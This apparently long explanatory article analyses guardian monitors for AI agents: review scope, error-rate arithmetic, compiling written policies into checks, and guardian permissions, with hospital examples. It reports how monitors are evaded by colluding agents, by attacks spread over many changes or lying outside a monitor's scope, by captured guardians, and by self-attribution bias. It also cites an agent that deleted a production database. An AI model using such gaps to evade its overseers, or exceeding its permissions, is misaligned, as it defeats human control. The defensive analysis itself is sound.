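| 0.5 | 12% | 12% | 27 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 24% | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 32% | 3 | 4 |

The history made no clear difference to either kind of error. At the 0.5 threshold, both reviewers cut successful attacks by about five-sixths, to 12%. With so few sessions, the true rate for each could plausibly be from 6% to 24%, so a moderate advantage for either reviewer could have been missed. The false-alarm counts do not give a rate per action. At the same threshold, the one-message monitor wrongly blocked something in 14 of the 50 harmless sessions. The workers usually found another way to proceed, and the number of problems they solved did not measurably fall.

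In a second test, two agents secretly worked together. The attack succeeded in 30% of sessions with no reviewer, 30% with the one-message monitor and 34% with the guardian, differences that could be due to chance. Each agent's actions could look harmless alone. The guardian's longer record did not solve this, because the guardian kept a separate history for each agent and never compared them.

A better-organised history might have helped. Xu cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over many code changes. Monitors that simply read more of the history were still easy to evade. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes did much better, and using it alongside other monitors cut evasion from 93% to 47%.

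Hagag and colleagues used attacks that did not adapt to the reviewer, so both designs probably look more effective than they are. Their results suggest that a guardian can judge many single acts of sabotage well enough without the history, and that the history helps only if it connects the right events.

### A fixed set of answers

A guardian that can answer only "allow" or "block" cannot invent a policy clause or propose a risky alternative. Ordinary code can check that the answer is valid, and developers can count errors without interpreting prose. A detector of unsupported claims can work the same way, labelling each sentence as supported or not. A valid answer can still be wrong, however, as when a guardian misreads a receipt and returns "allow".

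A guardian that must choose from a short list of answers fails when the right answer is not on it. If a receipt is too blurred to read, the guardian cannot know whether "allow" or "block" is correct. Adding a third option may not be enough. Xu gave models the option to answer "cannot verify" in cases where the record held too little evidence to decide, which made it the only correct answer. The models chose it 12.6% of the time on average, and none chose it more than 24% of the time. Some blocked almost everything, and others approved almost everything, including Llama-3.1-8B, which approved 98% of the leaks. A developer who adds such an option needs to test whether the guardian uses it, or have code detect missing evidence and send the case to a person.

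A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was. An operator can adjust the threshold on ORBIT's suspicion scores. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the one-message monitor's false alarms from 27 to 3 but raised attack success from 12% to 30%. A guardian that returned only a verdict would need a new prompt or new training to make the same change. *SafePyramid* doesn't show how much a yes-or-no format improves accuracy, because it changed the format and the number of rules together.

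### A reviewer with a separate job

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI give another reason for a narrow reviewer, which concerns incentives more than difficulty. They argue that training a worker to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Auto-review's only task is to decide whether an action should run, so deleting the branches does not help it complete that task. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate call to the model makes the approval policy easier to evaluate and improve.

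In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by having ten language models judge the same action in two positions. The action appeared either in a fresh conversation, as material from the user, or in the model's own earlier output. The models tended to judge it more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier output, especially when they had actually produced it.

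In one test, models rating code patches for correctness in a fresh conversation scored a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an injected instruction. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch had little effect.

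This is good evidence for putting the review in a separate conversation. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's explanation, since the experiment changed where the action appeared, not what the model was trying to achieve. It also gives no reason to prefer a narrow scope, because a guardian that judged every subject in a fresh conversation should benefit just as much.

A separate reviewer can still be pushed towards approval, for example when a company tunes it to interrupt less often. A reviewer built on the same model as the worker may also share its blind spots. A weak model may not be good enough even for this narrower job. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user wanted.

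### Harmful actions outside the scope

Even if narrowing lowers a guardian's error rate on its own subject, the company may end up with more undetected harm. Let c be the share of all harmful actions that lie within a guardian's scope, and m the share of those that it misses. It also misses everything outside its scope, so:

total miss rate = (1 − c) + c·m

In an illustrative example, two guardians each monitor the same 1,000 harmful actions. The broad guardian covers all of them (c = 1) and misses 20% (m = 0.20), so it lets 200 through. The narrow guardian misses only 5% of the actions it covers (m = 0.05), but it covers only 80% of them (c = 0.8). It lets through the 200 it doesn't cover and 40 of the other 800, so its total miss rate is 24%, compared with 20% for the broad guardian.

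The narrow guardian misses the same share of harmful actions as the broad one when (1 − c) + 0.05c = 0.20, where c is the share of harmful actions within its scope. This gives c = 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. More generally, if the broad guardian misses a share M of harmful actions and the narrow one misses a share m of those within its scope, the narrow one must cover at least (1 − M)/(1 − m) of harmful actions to match it. Better accuracy reduces this requirement only slightly, from 84% to 80% if the narrow guardian misses nothing within its scope.

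Coverage is also hard to measure. A developer can find m by testing the guardian on labelled examples, but finding c requires an estimate of all the harmful actions a worker might take. Attackers can also reduce coverage by learning the scope and acting outside it. If only half of harmful actions fell inside the scope, the narrow guardian in the example would miss 52.5% of them.

The formula leaves out two things that can favour a narrow guardian. It counts every harmful action equally, but a guardian that checks only payments might cover a small share of harmful actions but most of the money at risk. It also ignores false alarms. Xu measured both kinds of error in a test where monitors looked for leaks by comparing two runs of the same request. A narrow check compared only the value the user had asked for, while a broad check flagged any difference.

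| | Narrow check | Broad check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks caught in the requested value | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Leaks caught elsewhere in the reply | 1.4% | 90.4% |
| Harmless replies flagged | 0.9% | 75.7% |

The narrow check missed 98.6% of the leaks outside its scope, close to the formula's assumption that it would miss them all. If 80% of leaks were in the requested value, for example, the narrow check would miss about 20% of all leaks and the broad check about 2%. But the broad check flags three-quarters of harmless replies, so hardly anyone could use it. Both designs are extreme, and a sensible broad guardian would allow rewording, but the result shows why a company might knowingly accept a gap in coverage.

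### Several narrow guardians

One remedy is to add more narrow guardians until they cover most of the gap. Suppose five guardians together cover 95% of harmful actions, and each misses 5% of those within its scope. The total miss rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9.8%, less than half the broad guardian's rate.

The false alarms add up, however. Suppose all five guardians review every action, any one of them can block it, and each has an independent false alarm rate of 1%. An acceptable action then passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the panel blocks about 4.9% of acceptable actions. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, it would catch about 9 harmful actions and block about 490 acceptable ones. To bring the panel's false alarm rate down to 1%, each guardian would need a rate of about 0.2%. The panel's rate would be lower than 4.9% if the guardians tended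 to flag the same acceptable actions, and could fall to 1% if they always did.

Xu works out when another check is worth adding, assuming that each check catches everything in its scope and that false alarms are independent. If existing checks cover a share P of leaks, a new check covers a further share p, and its false alarm rate is q, then balanced accuracy improves only when:

p(1 − q)/q > P

With P at 80%, a new check with a 1% false alarm rate needs to cover another 0.8% of leaks. A check with a 20% false alarm rate would need to cover more than the 20% that remain, which is impossible. Balanced accuracy is a generous standard when harm is rare, because it gives the two error rates equal weight. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a check that covers another 1% of harmful actions and has a 1% false alarm rate catches one more harmful action in every 100,000 actions and blocks nearly 1,000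 more acceptable ones.

A company can avoid much of this by sending each action only to the guardian responsible for its subject. A payment would go to the payment guardian and a deletion to the file guardian, so the false alarm rate would stay near 1% and most actions would need one review. But the routing can go wrong, and an action sent to the wrong guardian is outside that guardian's scope. RePolicy-4B found the right policy among 50 about 97% of the time, which suggests that a model can do such sorting fairly well, at least on data like its own.

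Neither a panel nor a router deals with harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as one large expense claim split into five small ones. Another narrow guardian helps only if its scope is the pattern across claims, which requires it to read a longer record.

A company could also keep the broad guardian and add a narrow one where mistakes do the most harm. With the figures above, and assuming the two guardians' misses are independent, 20% of the harmful actions outside the narrow scope would get past the broad guardian, and 1% of those inside it would get past both. Together, the guardians would miss 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 4.8%, of all harmful actions. The real figure would probably be higher, because two language models may well miss the same difficult cases. The company would also have to deal with false alarms from both guardians.

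## How a written policy becomes a check

Whatever its scope, a guardian has to get from a sentence in a policy to a verdict on a tool call. Suppose a hospital's policy contains the rule "a nurse's account may not open billing records", and staff put their questions to a worker agent that answers them by querying the patient databases. The hospital could apply the rule in three ways:

- A programmer writes a deterministic check in advance. It looks up the user's role and the table named in the query, and refuses the query if they are "nurse" and "billing".
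- A model reads the policy and writes the check, which ordinary code then runs. The model may do this once, before the worker goes into service, or afresh for each request.
- A model reads the rule, the nurse's question and the proposed query, and decides directly whether the query breaks the rule. Auto-review and Claude Code's classifier work mainly like this.

The hospital could also put the rule in the worker's own instructions and do without a guardian. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared such instructions with a guardrail outside the worker that intervenes when the worker acts, using 580 test scenarios. The guardrail scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher, depending on the model. It rescued 19.9% of failed runs with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, but the other four-fifths still failed.

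### Checks on attributes

Hospitals had software for rules like this long before they had agents. The simplest kind, role-based access control, gives each role a list of things it may open. Attribute-based access control instead looks at characteristics of everything involved in the request, such as the user, the record and the time of day. A hypothetical pair of rules might read:

```
deny   if user.role = "nurse" and record.type = "billing"
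permit if user.role = "nurse" and record.type = "clinical"
          and record.ward = user.ward
```

With roles alone, the rule about wards would need a separate nursing role for every ward. *LLMAC* (2026) lists this "role explosion" as a weakness of role-based control, and the work of managing all the attributes as a weakness of attribute-based control. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) describes the two components that apply attribute-based rules. A policy decision point decides whether to permit a request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or stops it. For an agent, the enforcement point sits between the worker's tool call and the tool.

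The decision point needs attributes it can trust. It should take the user's role from the login system, because an injected instruction could make the worker claim that the user is a billing clerk. The tool's inputs are even less trustworthy because the worker writes them, so the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) avoids rules about inputs. It instead labels each tool with five attributes: the object it acts on, the action, and its sensitivity, privacy and integrity. These labels could not enforce the billing rule if the worker had one general query tool, because only the input shows which table is being queried. The hospital would need to split billing queries into a separate tool.

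### GuardAgent: a new check for each request

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, had a model write a new check every time. Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient has paid for a scan, and the worker queries the imaging and billing tables. GuardAgent would handle the case as follows:

1. It receives the hospital's rules, a description of the worker, the nurse's role and question, and the worker's log, which includes the query.
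2. It searches a memory of past cases for those whose text is most similar, measured by the number of single-character edits that would turn one text into the other. The past cases serve as worked examples.
3. A model writes a task plan: identify the kind of rule, list what a nurse may open, list what the worker opened, and write code to compare the two lists.
4. The model turns the plan into a short program. It may call only functions that developers have supplied, such as `CheckAccess`, because otherwise it tends to invent functions that don't exist.
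5. Python runs the program. The billing table is not on the nurse's list, so GuardAgent denies the action and gives the table as the reason. If the program crashes, the model can try to repair it up to three times.

Xiang and colleagues built two benchmarks. EICU-AC has 316 questions about intensive-care patients, asked by a physician, a nurse or an administrator, each with access to different databases. Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks with invented user profiles and six rules, such as one that bars users without a driver's licence from renting a car. The table converts their published percentages into counts. Every row used GPT-4 except the Llama Guard row, which used a model trained to moderate chat.

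| Method | EICU-AC: missed, of 162 | EICU-AC: false alarms, of 154 | Mind2Web-SC: missed, of 100 | Mind2Web-SC: false alarms, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 157 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Rules in the worker's prompt | 15 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| Model judging directly | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |
| GuardAgent | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

GuardAgent made four fewer errors than direct judgement on the hospital questions, but all of its errors were misses, while all of direct judgement's were false alarms. Its advantage was clearer in naming every forbidden database and column, which it did in 97.5% of the cases that called for a denial, compared with 67.9% for direct judgement. On the web rules, it missed fewer violations than direct judgement.

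In one of the study's cases, a nurse's question required the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses had no access to diagnosis. When a model judged the query directly, it added diagnosis to the nurse's permitted list and let the query through. A program that compares two lists cannot make that mistake, but GuardAgent still relies on a model to fill in the lists. If the model overlooks the billing table in the worker's query, the program will compare the wrong lists.

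People also gave GuardAgent functions and worked examples, and without them its accuracy on EICU-AC fell from 98.7% to 90.8%. The benchmark defines a violation by comparing the role's permissions with the databases a question needs, so a simple lookup that knew which databases the worker had opened should have made no errors. The hospital results are therefore better evidence that a model can read rules and logs than that a model is needed to enforce a rule about nurses and billing.

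### ShieldAgent: rules with weights

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does more of the work in advance, starting with whole documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook. GPT-4o extracts each policy with its definitions and the situations it covers, then rewrites it as logical rules made of statements that are either true or false. The billing rule would become something like "if the user is a nurse and the record is a billing record, do not open it". Further passes break up vague or compound rules and merge duplicates, and human experts can correct the result.

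ShieldAgent then groups the rules by action. When the worker tries to open a record, the guardian retrieves only the rules for that action. It uses search tools and smaller models to decide whether each statement, such as "this user is a nurse," is true, and runs code to see which rules the action would break.

The last step combines the rules by probability, using what is called a Markov logic network. Each rule has a weight. ShieldAgent compares the situation if the worker acts with the situation if it doesn't, and gives each a score of e^S, where S is the total weight of the rules satisfied. Dividing each score by the sum of the two gives a probability, and the guardian allows the action if:

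P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε

The operator chooses the tolerance ε, say −0.1. Suppose the billing rule has a weight of 2 and no other rule applies. Opening the record satisfies no rule and scores e⁰ = 1, while leaving it closed scores e² ≈ 7.4. The probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88. The difference is −0.76, which is below ε, so the guardian blocks the action.

Another rule, with a weight of 3, could require staff to open any record a doctor marks as urgent. If a doctor has marked this one, opening it scores e³ ≈ 20.1 against 7.4. The difference becomes +0.46, and the guardian allows the action because the urgent rule outweighs the billing rule.

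Chen and colleagues weight the rules because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false alarms. They learn the weights from actions labelled safe or unsafe. Weighting is sensible for doubtful rules, but if the hospital never allows nurses to open billing records, it needs a separate check that no other rule can outweigh.

They tested ShieldAgent on a benchmark of 3,110 samples, built from 960 instructions to web agents in six environments. One comparison method gave GPT-4o the whole policy, and another asked it about each rule in turn and flagged the run if any rule seemed broken. These figures average the results for two kinds of attack:

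| Method | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, each rule in turn | 81.8% | 16.6% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 32.5 |

Checking each rule separately produced the most false alarms. ShieldAgent did best, though on these averages its lead over GuardAgent is about 8 points, less than the 11.3% improvement in the paper's abstract. ShieldAgent was far too slow to run before every tool call. When it gave a web agent feedback during live tasks, the share of successful GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

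### Compiling the policy once

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and both systems call a model while the worker waits. Much of the later work compiles the policy into code in advance, so the check itself needs no model call.

The compiled rules are often broken. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a small open model turn an airline's and a shop's customer-service policies into candidate rules. They found structural defects in 29 of the 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the 53 shop candidates (13%). One clause required the agent to authenticate the user first, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. The hospital would have the same problem if a rule required confirming a person's role before opening any record, and the role was stored in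 a staff record.

Ordinary code can catch defects like this by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. This check is still needed with a stronger model, since 6 of 91 candidate rules from a frontier model depended on an input that the tool did not have. Other defects show up only in use. For example, a telecoms policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old transcripts. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

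After these repairs, the compiled rules cut the share of calls that broke the airline's policy, among those that changed something, from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). For the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The researchers measured this against their own encoding of the policies. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) warns that a model can produce different rules when run repeatedly on the same text. Yu and colleagues extract the rules five times and keep those that a majority of the runs agree on.

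*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) includes a mathematical proof that its checker applies its rules correctly. Without the checker, five small and medium-sized models made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade, and with it they made none. The proof more or less guarantees that result, so the effect on task success is more informative. Success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker simply refused a call. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the drop from 72.7% could be due to chance.

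The proof covers only the rules as written. A model drafted them and people corrected them, so a rule that both missed goes unchecked. The proof also depends on the checker receiving accurate facts and on every important call passing through it.

A policy can also lose some of its meaning when it is translated into code. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) loaded compiled policies into a standard access-control engine, which returned the expected result in all 390 tests. But the engine could not check conditions, and when the researchers exported conditional permissions as permanent ones, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) became broader than the written policy. For example, "A nurse may open billing records while covering the billing desk" would become "a nurse may open billing records", and the engine would correctly enforce the broader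 rule.

### Estimating the chance of a breach

All of these checks test whether the current action breaks a rule. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates how likely the worker is to break one later. It sorts recorded runs into a small number of states and counts how often the worker moves from each state to each of the others. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

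In a hypothetical chain for the hospital's worker, the account page links to the patient's bills, and "billing" is the unsafe state.

| Current state | Next: clinical | Next: account page | Next: billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Account page | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Billing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the clinical records, the worker can reach billing within two steps only through the account page, with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. From the account page, it can go there directly or stay for one step and then go, with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. If the operator requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe, the monitor does nothing in the clinical records, where the chance is 97%, but intervenes on the account page, where it is 64%. ProbGuard usually applies the same principle to the whole remaining run.

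Prediction adds little for the billing rule, because a fixed check can always refuse the last step. It is more useful when there is no single step that a check could refuse in time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. If the robot is still away after ten minutes, it has already broken the rule, and the check has no tool call to block.

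In the household tests, a GPT-4o-mini agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. With the 90% requirement, warning the agent cut unsafe runs to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. Stopping the agent cut unsafe runs to 2.6% and completion to 10.4%. ProbGuard also issued early warnings in a driving simulator. Requiring a 30% chance of staying safe caused no false alarms there, but requiring a 50% chance flagged three-quarters of the safe runs.

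The estimates depend on the recorded runs and on the choice of states. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, but by their own analysis, a statistical guarantee requires at least 185. The chain's probabilities depend only on the current state, so they do not reflect a permission the nurse received an hour ago unless the state includes that permission.

### What code misses and what models misread

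Once running, a compiled check has the same strengths and weaknesses as one written by hand. The important difference is between checks that run as code and checks that rely on a model's judgement, as four hypothetical cases show.

| Case | Fixed check | Model judging directly |
|---|---|---|
| The query names the billing table | Blocks every time | Should block, but may err |
| A clinical letter quotes the patient's bill | Allows, because the letter is not in the billing table | May notice the bill |
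| The nurse says the billing office asked her to look | Blocks | May believe her, rightly or wrongly |
| The worker writes a script that opens the table | Allows, unless it can tell what the script opens | May work it out from the script |

Two of these problems appeared in LeanGuard's tests. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop a worker from sending the user harmful messages. Attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without a guard. It also cannot tell what a general shell command will do, so it blocks such commands. Blocking them is safe, but a coding agent would be of little use without them.

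Code can also block an action that any person would allow. Yu and colleagues tested a banking agent under a rule that let it pay only people the user had named or paid before. The rule blocked payments to an attacker, but it also blocked a bill payment the user had requested, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. A model could have inferred that the user meant that account, but an attacker could exploit the same inference by planting a false bill.

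Some systems combine the two, which can obscure the model's role. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies its policy code in advance, but in its experiments a model reads the agent's data at run time and fills in the values that the code checks. If the model mistakenly records the nurse as a clerk, the verified code will let her in.

### Hard limits in code, and who maintains them

The usual proposal is to put hard limits in code and keep model judgement for ambiguous cases. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, argues that a system prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. He recommends running read-only queries automatically, requiring approval for some writes, and blocking destructive actions. Assaraf's company sells products in this area, but his argument doesn't depend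 on that, because the nurse's explanation cannot affect a check that doesn't take it as input.

If the code runs first and its refusal is final, a mistake by the model cannot open the billing table. The model then decides only the cases that the code leaves open, such as whether a letter that quotes a bill counts as a billing record. Having fewer cases for the model to review also saves time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model reviewed every call that would change something, the reviews lengthened test runs by 74% on average, while their own compiled check took microseconds per call. A model's mistake can still get past Anthropic's "hard blocks", because a model has to recognise that one applies.

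The main objection is that someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. LeanGuard needed 45 rules, in 583 lines of code, for three customer-service settings with 43 tools in total. For its tests on another benchmark, people also had to review descriptions of 199 tools. In those tests, the researchers granted no permission to change anything, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Using a model to compile the rules reduces the work, but in NOMOS a person still has to define the conditions that the rules can use.

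*AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns rules from logs so that people don't have to write them. It watches the worker during a trial period, then permits only the patterns of inputs, times and tool sequences it has seen. After 60 trial runs for each of two applications, it caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 acceptable runs. One learned rule let an agent read certain files only between 07:33 and 20:25. At the hospital, a rule like that could lock out the night shift. The system would also learn to let nurses open billing records if they had done so during the trial, even if the policy forbids it, because logs record only what people do.

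A policy that a model reads directly needs upkeep too, although a model may cope with small changes that break code. Suppose the hospital renames its billing table "accounts". A model would probably still recognise the records, but a coded check that denies nurses the table called "billing" would let them into the renamed one without an error message. If the check instead listed the tables each role may open and refused everything else, nurses would still be kept out, but billing clerks would also lose access until someone updated their list.

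## What a guardian should be permitted to do

A guardian's permissions determine what it can do once it has reached a verdict. If the hospital's worker is about to open billing records for a nurse, the guardian might only be able to log the attempt. With more permissions, it could refuse the query, cut the worker off from the database, or undo changes the worker has already made.

The usual starting point is least privilege, one of the design principles Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The argument holds even for a program that everyone trusts, so it applies to a guardian as much as to a worker.

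*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list for agents from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. The list adds a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Of the things a system has the privilege to do, agency covers those it can do without asking. A guardian that can suspend a worker has less agency if a person must confirm each suspension.

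### A ladder of powers

Suppose the hospital's worker can also change appointments and medication orders. The table lists five powers a guardian could have over the worker, from weakest to strongest. In the last column, an attacker has captured the guardian, meaning the attacker controls its output.

| Power | What the guardian can prevent | Harm if it is mistaken | Harm if an attacker captures it |
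|---|---|---|---|
| Read the worker's logs | Nothing by itself | None until someone relies on its reading | Leaks patient data, if it has any way to send data out |
| Raise an alert | Harm that a person can still stop in time | Wastes staff time, or gives false reassurance | Floods staff with alerts, or stays silent |
| Deny an action | That action | Holds up legitimate care | Blocks everything, or nothing |
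| Change the worker's permissions | Every later action of the same kind | Shuts the worker out of a whole task, or gives it too much access | Gives the worker access it should never have |
| Repair, or act with its own credentials | Further damage from an action that has already run | Overwrites correct records | Alters or deletes records without needing the worker |

Even read access carries some risk. If each ward has its own worker and one guardian reads all their logs, the guardian can see more patients' details than any single worker can.

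A guardian that can change permissions is much safer if it can only take them away. Removing a permission works like denying every later request that needs it. If the guardian could also grant permissions, a captured guardian could use the worker to do things that neither could do before.

A guardian that can make repairs is in effect another worker. To restore a medication order that the worker overwrote, it needs permission to write medication orders, and it could then invent a dose or follow an injected instruction, as the worker could. It could also do more than the repair requires. In a commentary for SC Media, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks cites a coding agent that encountered mismatched credentials in April and deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS. A repair agent will constantly encounter such faults because its job is to fix them.

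Microsoft's green agents have this kind of power, though The Indian Express reports that they work within policies and guardrails set by security teams. Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* advises customers to give each of these agents its own strictly limited permissions and keep it from taking irreversible actions. At the hospital, a guardian might restore an earlier medication order if it kept the version it replaced, but it should never delete an order.

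A guardian can also gain powers without anyone planning it. In guidance from July, Microsoft (2026) describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad role for reading data, then later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team grants more access than it meant to instead of redesigning the role. This could easily happen to a guardian, since its job is to find problems.

### The case for a guardian that can only deny

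A guardian that can only deny actions cannot enable the worker to do anything it couldn't do without a guardian. If an attacker controls every verdict, the worst cases are that the guardian denies nothing, which leaves the hospital as exposed as it would be without a guardian, or that it denies everything, which stops the worker.

The worker's actions may still get worse despite this guarantee about what it can do. For example, a worker might change a dose by cancelling the old order and entering a new one. If the guardian allows the cancellation but wrongly denies the new order, the patient has no order, whereas a worker without a guardian would have completed both steps. Developers can avoid this by having the guardian judge the two steps as a single action. A worker might also respond to a denial by trying something more harmful that the guardian misses.

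Needless stoppages also vary in how much harm they do. Blocking a change to a routine appointment is a nuisance, but blocking an allergy warning could injure someone. A hospital might reasonably let some actions run when the guardian fails, even though a coding tool should block its actions in that case.

A guardian that explains its denials has slightly more power than the argument assumes. Auto-review sends the worker a written rationale, and a captured guardian could put instructions in it. These instructions would add no actions to W, but they could make the worker more likely to choose a harmful one. Sending only a short code that identifies the broken rule would give the guardian much less room to include instructions.

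### When the guardian replaces a person

The argument also holds only if installing the guardian changes nothing else. Companies often install one so they can stop asking people for approval or let the worker do more. In those cases, the guardian should be compared with the arrangement it replaced. The number of harmful actions that run is the number of harmful requests multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. In the hypothetical figures below, a worker makes 1,000 requests a month, 10 of them harmful.

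| Who reviews the requests | Harmful requests | Miss rate | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful person | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| A person who approves nearly everything | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| A guardian alone | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| A guardian alone, with five times as many requests | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| A guardian and then a careful person | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |

Replacing the careful person with the guardian doubles the harm, while replacing the careless one cuts it by three-quarters. But the company loses that gain if it then gives the worker five times as much to do. The last row assumes that the guardian and the person make independent mistakes. That arrangement is the safest, but the person still has to review nearly every request, which most companies want to avoid.

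A company can find it hard to tell which row describes its current reviewers. Maor warns that people tire of approval prompts and stop reviewing them properly. Claude Code users' 93% acceptance rate fits that account, but most of the requests may have deserved approval. A company could find out by mixing harmless test requests that break the rules into the normal flow and counting how many its reviewers approve.

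### Codex keeps the boundary fixed

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer decides whether a request should run, but it cannot expand the set of folders the worker may edit, turn on network access or weaken protected paths. If it wrongly approves a command, that command runs outside the sandbox, but the limits still apply to the next one.

Switching to the sandbox with Auto-review reduces what the worker can do unchecked if the developer had previously turned the sandbox off. If the developer had been approving requests by hand, those requests now go to Auto-review instead, and the switch is safer only if Auto-review misses less than the developer did.

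A third developer might have kept the sandbox on and set Codex never to ask for approval. The worker then had no way out of the sandbox, so switching to Auto-review lets it do more. In the snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests for actions that needed approval. Most of these actions were presumably useful, which is why people want a way out of the sandbox. But compared with a closed sandbox, Auto-review can do more than deny, because each approval lets the worker take an action that the sandbox would have blocked.

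If too many ordinary requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. A developer might permit `cargo test`, which runs the tests of a project written in Rust, but not every command beginning with `python`. Even the narrow rule may allow more than it seems to, because a worker that can edit the tests can choose what code `cargo test` runs.

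### Dynamic Permissions moves the boundary

Under Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions, the worker's authority shrinks or expires with its task. According to Help Net Security, company-wide policies also prevent the worker from obtaining authority that its user lacks. Some higher-impact actions can require a person's verified approval. Employees keep their existing access throughout because the worker has its own identity.

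At the hospital, a worker rescheduling Tuesday's clinic might get permission to change Tuesday's appointments until it finishes. If it tried to cancel a medication order, the access system would block the request, and no model would have to judge the worker's intentions.

Permissions tend to build up when they have no expiry date. Microsoft's documentation describes the access of an agent with its own user identity as "persistent, accumulative", while an agent acting on a person's behalf has access only at the time of the request. Microsoft's July guidance warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice. *PAuth*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft Research, proposes limiting authorisation to the precise task. It argues that agents get overly broad permissions under current approaches such as OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account in another.

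It is hard to decide what access a task needs. If a model reads "sort out Tuesday's clinic" and concludes that the worker needs to change medication orders, the worker starts with too much access. Limiting the worker to the user's own authority helps when the user is a receptionist, but much less when the user is the chief pharmacist, whose authority is broader.

Restoring a permission means granting it again. Suppose the guardian suspends the worker's access to appointments at 02:00 and detects the mistake at 02:10. If the guardian can restore the access itself, an attacker who takes control of the guardian can undo any containment. The hospital could let the guardian remove permissions immediately but require a person, or a fixed rule that the guardian cannot change, to restore them. A wrong removal would then last longer, perhaps until morning if nobody on duty can reverse it.

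### More access can improve accuracy

Least privilege assumes that someone knows which permissions the job requires. For a guardian this can be unclear, because extra access may help it reach the right verdict. The best example is OpenAI's code reviewer, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025). This reviewer, a different system from Auto-review, comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) before developers merge them.

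Earlier code reviewers usually saw only the diff, a list of the lines added and removed, sometimes with a little surrounding code. Reading only the diff is fast, but the reviewer can't see how the change affects the rest of the program. Suppose a worker renames a function that calculates doses and updates the three places in the same file that use it, but misses a fourth in another file. The diff looks complete, but the fourth use will now fail. A reviewer that can search the whole repository can find it, and one that can run the program's tests may see the failure.

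When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the repository and the ability to run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI measures this by recall, which is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds (one minus the miss rate), and precision, which is the share of its warnings that are correct. The hypothetical guardian in the first section had a recall of 80% and a precision of about 47%, since 8 of the 17 actions it blocked were harmful. A developer can usually improve one measure at the expense of the other by changing how readily the reviewer comments, so a gain in both suggests that the reviewer became better at telling good code from bad.

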